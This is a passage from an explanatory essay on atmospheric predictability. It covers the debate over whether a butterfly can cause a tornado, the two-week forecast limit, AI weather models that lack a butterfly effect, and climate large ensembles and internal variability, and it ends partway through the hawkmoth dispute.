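The atmospheric scientists Roger Pielke Sr., Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that a butterfly cannot set off a distant tornado. They made the case in a 2024 paper in the magazine *Weatherwise*, which Pielke's son introduced in *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?* They then defended it in a letter to Physics Today, responding to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. The climate physicist Tim Palmer had presented Lorenz's fixed prediction horizon as the real butterfly effect.

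Pielke, Shen and Zeng accept that the atmosphere is sensitive to its starting state and that forecasts have a limit. They object only that viscosity would damp something as small as a flap before it could grow. Palmer replied in Physics Today that their argument is plausible but heuristic, since nobody has rigorously proved or disproved the effect. He also cited the shell-model result, which suggests that even single molecules might matter. Pielke later told Campbell that a flap cannot lead to a tornado "under any circumstances", while Shen told her that leading experts regard the idea as neither proven nor disproven.

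By simple arithmetic, the damping argument looks weak in breezy air. Viscosity takes about four seconds to substantially weaken a swirl five centimetres across, but eddies of that size turn over in 0.4 seconds, so the surrounding turbulence would mix up the disturbance well before viscosity could remove it. In almost still air, eddies turn over much more slowly, and viscosity could remove the disturbance first. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* adds that a flap need not be a small disturbance compared with other motions of its own size.

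Two sets of simulations have tested what happens to very small disturbances. In *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence*, Valadão, Cencini and colleagues (2026) used a two-dimensional model of a rotating, layered fluid. They made a tiny local change at 18 places, half inside vortices and half between them, and compared each result with an undisturbed run. In the two cases they examined most closely, the energy of the difference fell at first, as Pielke, Shen and Zeng would expect, and then grew exponentially. The fall usually lasted longer inside a vortex, because the fluid there moves in near-circles and the disturbance mostly travels with it, with little effect on the surrounding flow.

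In further runs with hundreds of random positions, narrower disturbances took longer to recover. Those at least ten times as wide as the scale at which viscosity dominates did not shrink on average. If the same ratio held in the breezy air, only disturbances narrower than about half a centimetre would shrink at first, and a butterfly is wider than that. But the comparison is loose, because the model is two-dimensional and the runs stopped before the disturbance had spread to the large eddies.

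In the other test, Valadão and colleagues used a shell model and disturbed it only at scales smaller than the smallest eddies, where viscosity is strongest. The disturbance shrank for about 8.5 turnovers of the smallest eddies, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, before it began to grow. In the breezy air, the shrinking would last about a sixth of a second. When they added thermal noise, the difference between runs stopped shrinking once it reached the level of the noise, then grew just as it would have without the initial disturbance.

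Viscosity can make a very small disturbance, such as a butterfly's wingbeat, impossible to distinguish from the motion of molecules. But the weather would be no more predictable without such disturbances, because two atmospheres that differed only in their thermal noise would still end up with different gusts.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to cause a tornado. Shen's summary of the letter to Physics Today says that a flap is damped too strongly to cause one "directly" at such a distance. That is right if "directly" means that the flap's own motion must reach Texas, since a tornado gets its energy from the storm around it. But Lorenz's argument requires only that the flap slightly rearrange eddies that already have plenty of energy. No simulation has followed such a change from a few centimetres up to the size of a storm, so the evidence supports neither Pielke's categorical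 denial nor a claim that any particular flap has set off a tornado.

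## Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

Random molecular motion alone may make kilometre-wide gusts unpredictable within about 17 minutes, yet forecasters can predict storms thousands of kilometres across more than a week ahead. Since 1966, most estimates of how far ahead such forecasts could ever reach have stayed near two weeks, although the evidence for them has changed almost completely.

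### Where the two weeks came from

In the mid-1960s the meteorologist Jule Charney and several colleagues studied whether a worldwide system of weather observations was feasible. To estimate how far ahead such a system might allow forecasts, modellers ran simulations of the atmosphere twice with slightly different starting temperatures. Warren Washington, who helped run one of these experiments, writes in UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that after three or four simulated weeks, the two runs had entirely different storms but the same averages over time.

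Charney's group found that forecast errors doubled about every five days, and put the limit of forecasting at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. Errors that double every five days grow sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate makes sense if starting errors are about a seventh of their maximum size. But halving the starting errors would add five days, so a five-day doubling time doesn't imply that forecasts must stop at two weeks.

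The early models also gave different results. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites one set of runs that lost all predictability after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the disturbance. In another model, errors grew slowly for a month because the simulated weather was nearly periodic, then began to double every six or seven days. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two-week limit is a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models rather than a law of physics. That fairly describes the 1966 figure, but later estimates rest on much better simulations.

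As models improved, the estimated doubling time of errors fell. Lorenz (1975) reported that large models generally gave doubling times of two to four days. Faster error growth should shorten the range of useful forecasts, but forecasters also learned to measure the starting state much more accurately and built better models. Useful forecasts of large weather patterns reached about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten days by 2018.

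### What better measurements could gain

Meteorologists distinguish two limits on forecasting. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasts are useful with today's models and measurements. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could be useful if both were nearly perfect.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated both with the European forecasting centre's model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 kilometres wide. They ran groups of ten forecasts from six starting dates, three in December and three in June. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in today's measurements, and in the other by a tenth of that. Because every forecast used the same model, any differences between them came from the starting states.

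With today's uncertainty in the starting state, the forecasts were as different as random weather after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of that uncertainty, they reached this point after 14 to 15 days. In early January 2016, for example, northern Europe had a severe cold spell while most of the United States was near normal or slightly warm. A forecast started 15 days earlier from a nearly perfect, minutely altered state instead predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

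Zhang and colleagues found that a simple equation describes the growth of the differences well:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum. α is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems, and β describes the error that spreads up from small-scale motions such as thunderstorms. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth as the error approaches its maximum.

If β were zero, this would be ordinary chaos, with no fixed limit. With β above zero, an error appears even when ε starts at zero. Solving the equation for that case gives the time until the error reaches half its maximum:

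T = ln(2 + α/β) / (α + β)

This time is finite, so better measurements cannot extend the forecast beyond it. According to Zhang and colleagues, halving today's starting error would gain about two days. If every halving gained as much, reducing the error to a tenth would gain between six and seven days, but in their runs it gained only three to five. Further reductions might gain only hours or even minutes, though this is an extrapolation, since the smallest starting error they tested was a tenth of today's.

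The limit also depends strongly on the size of the weather pattern. These are the times from the runs with the smaller starting error:

| Size of the pattern | Time until errors reach full size |
|---|---|
| Less than 200 kilometres | Under 3 days |
| Less than 400 kilometres | Under 5 days |
| Less than 1,000 kilometres | Under 10 days |
| Large weather systems | About 15 days |

Other models produce similar results for mid-latitudes. In a single pair of ten-day runs of an American model on a 3-kilometre grid, errors grew at much the same speed. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, compared nearly identical runs on a 4-kilometre grid, which is fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review this experiment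 and related ones by Judt and Selz, and report that errors levelled off after 17 days in mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

Tropical weather isn't necessarily easier to forecast, even though its predictability limit is longer. *Scales of predictability at different latitudes* describes the tropics as having little short-term predictability but more long-term statistical predictability. *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (Judt, 2020) concludes that forecasts still fall short of the limit everywhere, especially in the tropics.

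All these figures are for single forecasts of the weather at one moment. An ensemble average keeps some skill for longer because averaging removes the details on which the members disagree. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate of up to about 23 days. Different limits apply to monthly and yearly averages.

### Why butterflies are not the main problem yet

In the experiments with a tenth of today's starting error, the differences took three or four days to grow as large as the errors real forecasts start with. Small disturbances, such as a butterfly's wingbeats, matter mostly during those first days. Real forecasts already start with larger errors in the positions and strengths of weather systems, and these errors keep growing even without small disturbances.

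Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, also found that errors spreading up from clouds set the intrinsic limit but are unimportant on average at today's level of uncertainty. Today, the patterns that are already wrong become more wrong. The spread from small scales to large ones dominates only when the starting errors are very small.

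Clouds make small differences grow quickly because water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which drives strong upward currents. In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2016), simulated storms in dry air became more predictable without limit as the starting error shrank. In moist air with vigorous convection, rapid error growth from small scales dominated. Zhang and colleagues saw the same process in their global runs. After one day, the differences were mostly in areas of rain, and by the third day they had spread throughout the mid-latitudes.

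Better measurements and better ways of combining them could therefore still improve forecasts considerably. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts could reach about a week further ahead, somewhat more than Zhang and colleagues estimated, and expect most of that gain to come from more accurate initial conditions.

The limits are averages, however. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018) points out that small errors sometimes grow explosively within the first two weeks, and that forecasters need ensembles to recognise when this happens.

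### Starting states chosen with hindsight

In 2025 and 2026, Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with an AI weather model called GraphCast. Models of this kind are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how the state of the atmosphere at one time relates to its state some hours later, rather than solving the equations of fluid flow. To make a longer forecast, the network repeatedly uses its own output as the next input. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

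Vonich and Hakim looked for the starting state from which GraphCast would best reproduce weather that had already happened. They began with the ERA5 state and made a forecast, then compared it with what followed. Since GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change in each starting number would affect the total error L. They then adjusted the starting state x in the direction that reduced the error:

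new x = x − η ∂L/∂x

where η sets the size of the adjustment. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for periods three days longer at each stage. (Derivatives along a chaotic trajectory become unmanageable over long periods, as they do in Lorenz's three-equation model. Starting with short forecasts kept the search under control.)

They did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data. On average, the mean squared error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. Because the errors are squared, an 86% reduction leaves a typical error at about 37% of its original size.

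For 61 of the starting dates, Vonich and Hakim also fitted all of the next 32 days. They measured skill by correlating the forecast's departures from normal weather with the actual departures. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while this correlation is at least 0.6, and the adjusted forecasts stayed above that level for 27.5 days. They still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

These forecasts show that GraphCast can follow the real large-scale weather for about a month from some starting states. But nobody could have made the forecasts at the time, because finding each starting state required a record of the following weeks' weather. The corrections also changed quickly from day to day, and applying the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

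The adjusted states may not describe the atmosphere more accurately. A change that improves GraphCast's forecast could correct an error in ERA5, or it could compensate for an error in GraphCast. To distinguish between these possibilities, Vonich and Hakim put all 732 adjusted states into another neural network, Pangu-Weather. The improvement there peaked at 21% after four days, compared with 62% in GraphCast at the same point, and some forecasts became worse. Much of the benefit was therefore specific to GraphCast.

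The 21% may understate how much the adjustments corrected real errors, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses, leaves out some of the adjusted variables and works on a finer grid. Some corrections also make physical sense. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements independently suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But both networks were trained on ERA5, so they may share some errors, and a correction that improves both their forecasts could still be wrong.

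Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale disturbances limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that. They think the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least a month at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect those scales only weakly.

The search used the later weather, which weakens this argument. Suppose a thunderstorm too small for GraphCast to represent shifts a storm track on day eight. The record includes the effect of that shift, and the search can imitate it by slightly altering the large-scale starting state. GraphCast's own sensitivity makes this easier. Vonich and Hakim found that small differences in its forecasts double about once a day, so a change of one millionth of full size can alter the whole pattern 20 days later. Longer forecasts required increasingly fine adjustments, and beyond 14 days ordinary computer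 precision was no longer enough.

So the experiment does not refute the intrinsic limit as Zhang and colleagues measured it, which concerns how quickly nearly identical states separate when the later weather is unknown. Vonich and Hakim instead define the limit as the time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast error. They also acknowledge that finding these improved starting states in real time is an unsolved problem. If someone did find them without using later weather, that would be strong evidence for a longer limit.

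### Weather models without butterflies

Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small disturbances grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in physics-based ones. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that this does little harm to ordinary forecasts, because today's measurement errors are large enough to hide the difference. The slower growth matters when researchers use AI models to study sensitivity to initial conditions.

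AI weather models are still chaotic. As in Lorenz's three-equation model, two nearly identical starting states separate exponentially, at about the same rate however small the difference is. In physics-based models with fine detail, smaller errors grow faster, and this faster growth sets Lorenz's fixed limit. AI models lack it, which is why Selz warned that they "incorrectly suggest infinite predictability".

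In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to the training data. ERA5 contains no motions much smaller than its grid, and it leaves out some variables. Developers also usually train a network to predict the weather in steps of 6 to 24 hours, which removes fast changes. This is coarse-graining, because the network receives the same data for many different states of the real atmosphere.

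Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation on the Lorenz 96 model, which has eight slow variables that stand for large-scale weather. Each is connected to 32 fast variables that stand for smaller motions. The full equations are known to have a butterfly effect. The researchers trained networks of identical design on different versions of the model's output. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all the variables, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the original simulation.

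The networks with the coarsest data forecast the slow variables well but had no butterfly effect. Small errors in their slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The networks with complete data reproduced the fast growth of very small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own. As the step became shorter, small disturbances grew faster and began to spread from small patterns to large ones, but forecasts stayed useful for less time, falling from 9.3 days with the 24-hour step to 2.0 days with the 1-hour step.

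The Pangu-Weather result has more than one possible cause. A two-day forecast takes 48 applications of the one-hour network but only two of the 24-hour network, so small faults in the one-hour network have many more chances to build up. That network also behaved unphysically near the poles and produced too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its error growth "butterfly-like" rather than a real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 test is more convincing because adding the fast variables made the error growth more realistic and the forecasts worse even when the time step stayed the same.

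### How leaving out detail can improve a forecast

A neural network can forecast better with less detailed data. Physics-based models usually benefit from a finer grid, because they can calculate more of the motion directly instead of approximating what happens inside each cell. A neural network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones from the data. It then does not represent individual thunderstorms, so errors in their positions cannot spread to the larger weather pattern.

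Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, note that many AI weather models act like filters that keep broad patterns and suppress small ones. This is partly because of how developers train them. If training penalizes squared error, a model that predicts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm should have been and once where the model put it. When the storm's position is uncertain, a smooth average scores better.

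However, this blurring does not seem to be the main reason the butterfly effect is missing. All of the Lorenz 96 networks used squared error, and those with complete data still showed rapid error growth. Some AI models that produce sharp forecasts also lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that it was missing even in networks trained only on simulations, so the explanation suggested by earlier work, the way ERA5 combines observations with a model, cannot be the only cause.

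Coarse-graining may also help explain why AI forecasting works. An older approach was to search past records for a day that closely resembled today and assume the same weather would follow. One researcher estimated that finding a close enough match for the whole globe would take about 10^30 years of records, whereas AI weather models learn from about 40. Neural networks use data far more efficiently than a search for matching days, but the smoother, coarse-grained system they learn is probably also easier to predict.

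Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another sign of this smoothness by training networks to run the weather backwards. Friction erases small differences over time, so calculating backwards should amplify small errors rapidly. When they ran the Lorenz 96 equations in reverse, the calculation blew up almost at once. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct past weather for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for an equivalent network running forwards. In the Lorenz 96 tests, networks lost this ability when trained on complete data.

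### Models that produce many possible forecasts

Newer AI weather models use random numbers to produce an ensemble of forecasts from one starting state. Developers train them to represent the range of possible outcomes, so one might expect them to handle small uncertainties better. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in September 2026: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS. They compared 50 five-day forecasts from each with the European centre's physics-based ensemble.

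The differences between ensemble members grew realistically in patterns of about 4,000 kilometres and larger, and in all four models the uncertainty gradually moved towards larger scales. Chen and colleagues report that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. The clearest case is NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based model of large-scale flow with a neural network for the rest. In patterns of about 400 kilometres, its members began with less than a tenth of the variation in the physics-based ensemble. That variation shrank at first and then levelled off too low, when it should have grown quickly to full size.

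The evidence about the other three is weaker. Their members already differed about as much as possible at 400 kilometres in the first forecast, so rapid growth could not appear, and Chen and colleagues used only one starting date. Their energy measurements show a more general problem, which is that a model can have a realistic amount of small-scale variation without reproducing the process that creates it. Over the five days, small-scale motions lost energy in the physics-based ensemble but gained it in GenCast and AIFS-ENS.

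### What an insensitive model can show

If adding a small puff of wind to an AI weather model hardly changes its forecast for several days, that is no evidence that the real atmosphere is just as insensitive. The atmosphere might be, but the training data might also have averaged away the motions through which the puff would have acted. The Lorenz 96 experiment shows that this second explanation is a serious possibility, because networks trained on coarse data were insensitive to small disturbances even though the system they imitated was not.

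A network trained on coarse data would lack small-scale error growth whether or not large-scale motions mostly govern how predictable the atmosphere is. This weakens Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that the missing growth in AI models may be a sign of that large-scale control rather than a defect. Accurate forecasts don't settle the question, since the Lorenz 96 networks that forecast best also had the least accurate responses to small errors.

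Physics-based models with fine grids are a better guide to small disturbances, because they calculate at least some of the motions through which errors spread. In the simulations that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used for comparison, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that these models also have faults. Even a grid of a few kilometres is too coarse to represent anything as small as an individual gust or a butterfly.

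## Climate averages across repeated simulations

Nobody can forecast New York's weather for a particular day in July several months ahead, but it is safe to rule out snow. Hammett points out that butterflies flapping their wings cannot make it snow there in July. They might make it rain six times that month instead of seven, or on the 28th instead of the 30th.

### What keeps July warm

New York receives nearly three times as much sunlight in mid-July as in mid-January because the Earth's axis is tilted, and no disturbance of the air can change that. The ocean steadies the temperature further. Its top three or four metres need as much heat to warm by one degree as the entire atmosphere does. (Snow did fall in New England in June 1816, but that was after the eruption of Tambora had dimmed the sunlight, which is a forcing.)

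The temperature of the whole planet has another restraint, which is that a warmer Earth radiates more heat to space. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, illustrate this balance with a simple model that adds random weather to the Earth's heat budget. Its basic form is

C dT/dt = F − κT + w

Here T is how far the global temperature is from its usual value, and C is the heat needed to warm each square metre of the surface by one degree. F is the forcing, w is the irregular heating and cooling that the weather causes, and κ is the extra heat each square metre loses to space for every degree of warming, about 1.2 watts.

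If κ were zero, the random pushes from the weather would add up, and the gap between two runs would typically grow as the square root of time. With κ above zero, the planet loses heat faster after a warm push and more slowly after a cold one, so the effect of each push fades. If C is the heat capacity of the top 70 metres of the ocean, about half of the effect is gone after five years.

A butterfly can change the order of the pushes in w, but not their typical size or the values of F and κ. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air raises F by about 4 watts per square metre. T then settles at F/κ, a little over 3 degrees higher, though this takes centuries because of the deep ocean.

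### Thirty runs of one model

Researchers measure how much chaos can change the climate by running one model many times with the same forcing and slightly different starting states. *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes 30 such runs, which simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice from 1920 to 2100. In 28 of them, the starting air temperatures differed from those of the first run only by random amounts of about 10^−14 degrees, roughly the size of a computer's rounding errors. The remaining run started with ocean temperatures from one day earlier.

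Every run used the same history of greenhouse gases and other outside influences up to 2005, followed by the same high-emissions scenario. Within weeks, no trace of the starting state remained in the atmosphere. A difference of 10^−14 degrees must double about 50 times to reach 10 degrees. At one doubling every three days, this would take five months, so the smallest errors in the model must have grown much faster.

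Climate scientists call the remaining spread among the runs internal variability. The average of all the runs estimates the forced response, which is the change due to the forcing alone. By 2100, after 180 years of entirely different weather, the world had warmed by about 5 degrees in every run. Chaos had made the runs differ by about 0.4 degrees, less than a tenth of the warming.

This spread may be slightly too small, because all 30 runs began with essentially the same ocean, and the deep ocean can remember its state for thousands of years. According to the Climate Data Gateway, the newer CESM2 Large Ensemble also uses different ocean states. Eighty of its runs start from four selected states of the ocean, with 20 runs for each that differ by about 10^−14 degrees. (If an ocean has two lasting regimes, an ensemble can split into two groups, and its average may describe neither.)

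### Short trends in global temperature

Internal variability matters much more over a decade than over a century. Kay and colleagues also ran the model for over a thousand years with conditions fixed at those of 1850. The long-run trend was practically zero, but some 20-year periods warmed or cooled at up to 0.2 degrees per decade. The largest 10-year trends were about twice as large.

If each year's temperature were independent of the last, doubling the length of a period would reduce the chance variation in its trend by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. In the model, the factor was only about 2. A likely reason is that the ocean stores heat from one year to the next, so ten successive years provide fewer than ten independent samples.

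With rising greenhouse gases, the same random swings occur on top of steady warming. For periods starting between 1990 and 2009, every 20-year trend in the ensemble was upward, but some 10-year trends were downward. For periods starting between 2030 and 2049, no 10-year trends were downward.

The real climate resembles a single run, so short records are hard to interpret. Global surface warming slowed after the mid-1990s, and some researchers looked for a special cause. Kay and colleagues found that the observed trends were within the range of their runs, though towards the lower end. Internal variability could therefore have produced the slowdown, though volcanic eruptions, another proposed explanation, may also have contributed.

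### Why regional trends disagree

Regional trends can differ in direction as well as size between runs with identical forcing. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warmed by about 3 degrees in one of Kay and colleagues' runs and cooled by about 3 degrees in another. Between 2013 and 2046, winters in part of Asia cooled by 3 degrees in one run and warmed by 6 in another.

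Deser, Phillips and colleagues, in *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years*, studied trends from 2010 to 2060 in two other ensembles, 40 runs of the CCSM3 model and 17 runs of the ECHAM5 model. In the CCSM3 runs, the forced response was a winter warming of 2.1 degrees averaged over the contiguous United States. Internal variability reduced the warming by 1.3 degrees in the coolest run, to 0.8, and increased it by 1.3 degrees in the warmest, to 3.4.

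Rainfall was even less certain. The forced response in summer was an extra 0.13 millimetres of rain a day across the same area. In two contrasting runs, internal variability lowered this by 0.31 millimetres in one and raised it by the same amount in the other, so the first became drier and the second much wetter.

Much of the disagreement between runs comes from slow changes in the winds. In one CCSM3 run, winter air pressure rose over the North Pacific, and the winds brought more cold air from the north into Canada. In another, pressure fell there, and the winds brought warm sea air into western Canada. One pattern of pressure changes accounted for 59% of the variation in winter pressure trends among the 40 runs.

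The signal-to-noise ratio divides the forced response by the typical difference between one run and the average. If trends follow a bell curve, a single run has an 84% chance of trending in the same direction as the forced response when the ratio is 1, and a 98% chance when it is 2. For rainfall in the United States, the ratio was generally below 1. Wetter and drier trends were about equally likely in much of the east in winter and in much of the continent in summer.

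A longer period makes warming easier to detect. Over 25 years, the chance of warmer winters was only 55 to 75% in northwestern and southeastern North America, depending on the model. Over 50 years, the chance exceeded 95% almost everywhere. If successive winters vary independently and the warming is steady, doubling the period raises the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor of 2.8. A 75% chance of warming over 25 years then becomes about 97% over 50.

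### Seattle and the world

The table compares the world's land with single cities in the same 40 CCSM3 runs. For each place, it gives the winter warming from 2005 to 2060 in the runs with the smallest and largest trends.

| Area | Least warming (degrees) | Most warming (degrees) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| United States | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Seattle | −0.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
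| Phoenix | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In one run, Seattle's winters became slightly colder over 55 years even though the world's land warmed by more than 2 degrees. The range across runs for all land is about a tenth of Seattle's. Averaging about 100 places that each varied as much as Seattle, but independently, would reduce the range tenfold by the 1/√N rule. The model divides the land into more than 2,000 cells. If they all varied independently, the range would be only about 0.1 degrees, so neighbouring cells must vary together.

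Averaging over a larger area does not always narrow the range across runs. The United States has a wider range than Phoenix or Mazatlán, because the same winds can warm or cool most of the country at once, and temperatures vary less in the far south. The average over all land is steadier partly because winds move heat around without creating it. In the runs where the United States warmed most, parts of Canada and China tended to warm less.

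Kumar and Ganguly (2016), in *Characterizing climate predictability and model response variability*, measured how the size of an area affects agreement among Kay and colleagues' 30 runs. They compared changes in 30-year averages over circles ranging from 1,250 kilometres across to the whole globe. Their measure of agreement is 1 if every run shows the same change and 0 if the changes are random. Agreement was lowest for single grid cells and highest for the whole globe. It was already high for local temperature, but for rainfall it was high only over a larger area or in a later period.

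### When chaos is the main source of uncertainty

Climate projections are also uncertain because models respond differently to the same forcing and because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit. If M, I and S are the variances due to the choice of model, internal variability and the emissions scenario, then

internal variability's share = I / (M + I + S)

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, estimated these shares from ensembles of seven models, with 16 to 100 runs each. For ten-year averages of global temperature, internal variability, the spread due to chaos, matters most at the beginning of the projection. Differences between models then dominate until about the middle of the century, when the choice of scenario becomes more important. Internal variability stays about the same size,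 but its share shrinks because the other two sources grow.

Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022), in *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*, did a similar calculation for days so hot or wet that they occurred about once in ten years between 1995 and 2014. Their results and Lehner and colleagues' show how much the share depends on the quantity:

| Quantity | Period | Share due to internal variability |
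|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | End of the century | Close to zero |
| Very hot days, averaged over the globe | End of the century | About 20% |
| Summer rainfall in the Sahel | First half of the century | 40 to 80%, depending on the model |
| Winter rainfall near Seattle | End of the century | Over 70% |

For very wet days, internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty throughout the century in most of the world, though not in some tropical regions such as West Africa.

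A better climate model cannot remove the uncertainty due to chaos. Blanusa and colleagues calculate the most that a perfect model could narrow a projection's range as

1 − √((I + S) / (M + I + S))

Suppose internal variability makes up 70% of the variance in Seattle's winter rainfall and differences between models make up the rest. A perfect model would then narrow the range by only 16%. A city choosing the size of its storm drains has to plan for a wide range of rainfall however good the models become.

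The wide range for the Sahel shows that models also differ in how strong their internal variability is. At the start of the century, the share of uncertainty in global temperature that comes from internal variability differs by almost 50 percentage points depending on which model is used to estimate it. Lehner and colleagues conclude that at least some models must have the wrong amount of variability. An ensemble therefore measures the effect of chaos in one model, which may be larger or smaller than the effect in the real climate.

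### Why a few runs are not enough

Before large ensembles existed, researchers often estimated the forced response by fitting a smooth curve to a single run and treating the fluctuations around it as internal variability. But chaos can also produce swings that last for decades, and the curve wrongly includes these in the forced response. Lehner and colleagues applied this method to several runs of one model, treating each run as if it came from a different model. The estimated forced responses differed, even though the true one was the same in every run. For temperatures in the British Isles, this false difference made up between 10% and 50% of the total uncertainty at its largest.

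By the 1/√N rule, averaging three runs leaves 58% of the random part, and averaging fifty leaves 14%. Lütjens and colleagues examined a three-run average in which the temperature around Greenland and Iceland still fluctuated by up to 1.5 degrees from year to year.

This remaining noise can mislead researchers who train neural networks to imitate climate models. Lütjens and colleagues trained a network and a much simpler linear method to estimate how local rainfall responds to emissions. They trained both on averages of 1 to 50 runs and tested them on the average of all 50. The linear method was more accurate with three runs, the two were about equal with six, and the network was more accurate with more. With few runs, the network had learned some of the slow random swings as if emissions had caused them. For temperature, the linear method was more accurate regardless of the number of runs.

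Comparing pairs of runs isolates internal variability in another way. Gruber, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models*, used 50 runs of a regional model with cells about 12 kilometres wide. They studied the monthly water balance of Spain and Portugal, which is rainfall minus the water that could evaporate. Each run is the sum of a part that all the runs share and a random part with standard deviation σ. Subtracting one run from another removes the shared part. If δ is the difference that remains, then

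σ = √(½ × average of δ²)

The variability they calculated this way matched the main patterns in a reconstruction of the real weather from 1991 to 2020. They also found that variability declines in drought-prone regions and seasons, and declines further in a world 3 degrees warmer. With less variation from year to year, a very dry summer is less likely to be followed by a wet one, so persistent drought becomes more likely. A forcing can therefore change internal variability as well as the average.

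### Errors that every run shares

Subtracting one run from another also removes any mistake that both contain. If a model warms too quickly, all its runs will too, so their close agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Comparing an ensemble with observations can reveal some of these mistakes. In recent decades, the surface of the Southern Ocean cooled more than it did in any of Kay and colleagues' 30 runs. If the real climate were just another run of the model, the chance of it cooling more there than all the others would be only 1 in 31. That suggests a fault in the model, and Kay and colleagues note that its ocean takes up too little heat in that region. But the evidence is weaker than the odds suggest, because someone who compares many regions will probably find a few mismatches by chance.

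Some errors come from leaving out a process. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, give the example of the Antarctic ozone hole, which depends on chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. A model without these reactions would never produce the hole, whatever its starting state.

### The hawkmoth dispute

In 2013 Erica Thompson proposed the name "hawkmoth effect" for the idea that tiny errors in a model's equations can ruin its predictions, just as tiny errors in the starting state can. She chose the hawkmoth because it is better camouflaged than the butterfly. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and several colleagues used the idea to criticize nonlinear models in general, including all detailed climate models. They argued that even the slightest error in such a model's equations undermines the probabilities it gives decision-makers,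 and that anyone who relies on the model should have to show that it is immune to this problem.

Their concern is easy to justify for forecasts of the exact state. Suppose that errors grow at a rate λ and that a fault in the equations adds a new error ε per day. The total error E then follows

dE/dt = λE + ε

If errors grow at a rate λ and faulty equations add new error at a constant rate ε, a starting error of δ grows to (δ + ε/λ)e^(λt) − ε/λ after time t. The faulty equations therefore have much the same effect as an extra starting error of ε/λ. Suppose errors double every three days and δ is a thousandth of full size. An ensemble that varies only the starting state will then give a horizon, the time until errors reach full size, of 30 days. If the equations also add an error of 1% of full size each day, the real horizon is about 14 days, and the ensemble's members will stay close to one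 another long after they have all become inaccurate.

Nabergall and colleagues accept that errors in a model sometimes matter more than errors in its starting state, and they use Hurricane Sandy as an example. Seven to ten days before the storm struck in 2012, the European forecasting centre's ensemble accurately predicted landfall near New York, while the American ensemble predicted that the storm would move out to sea.

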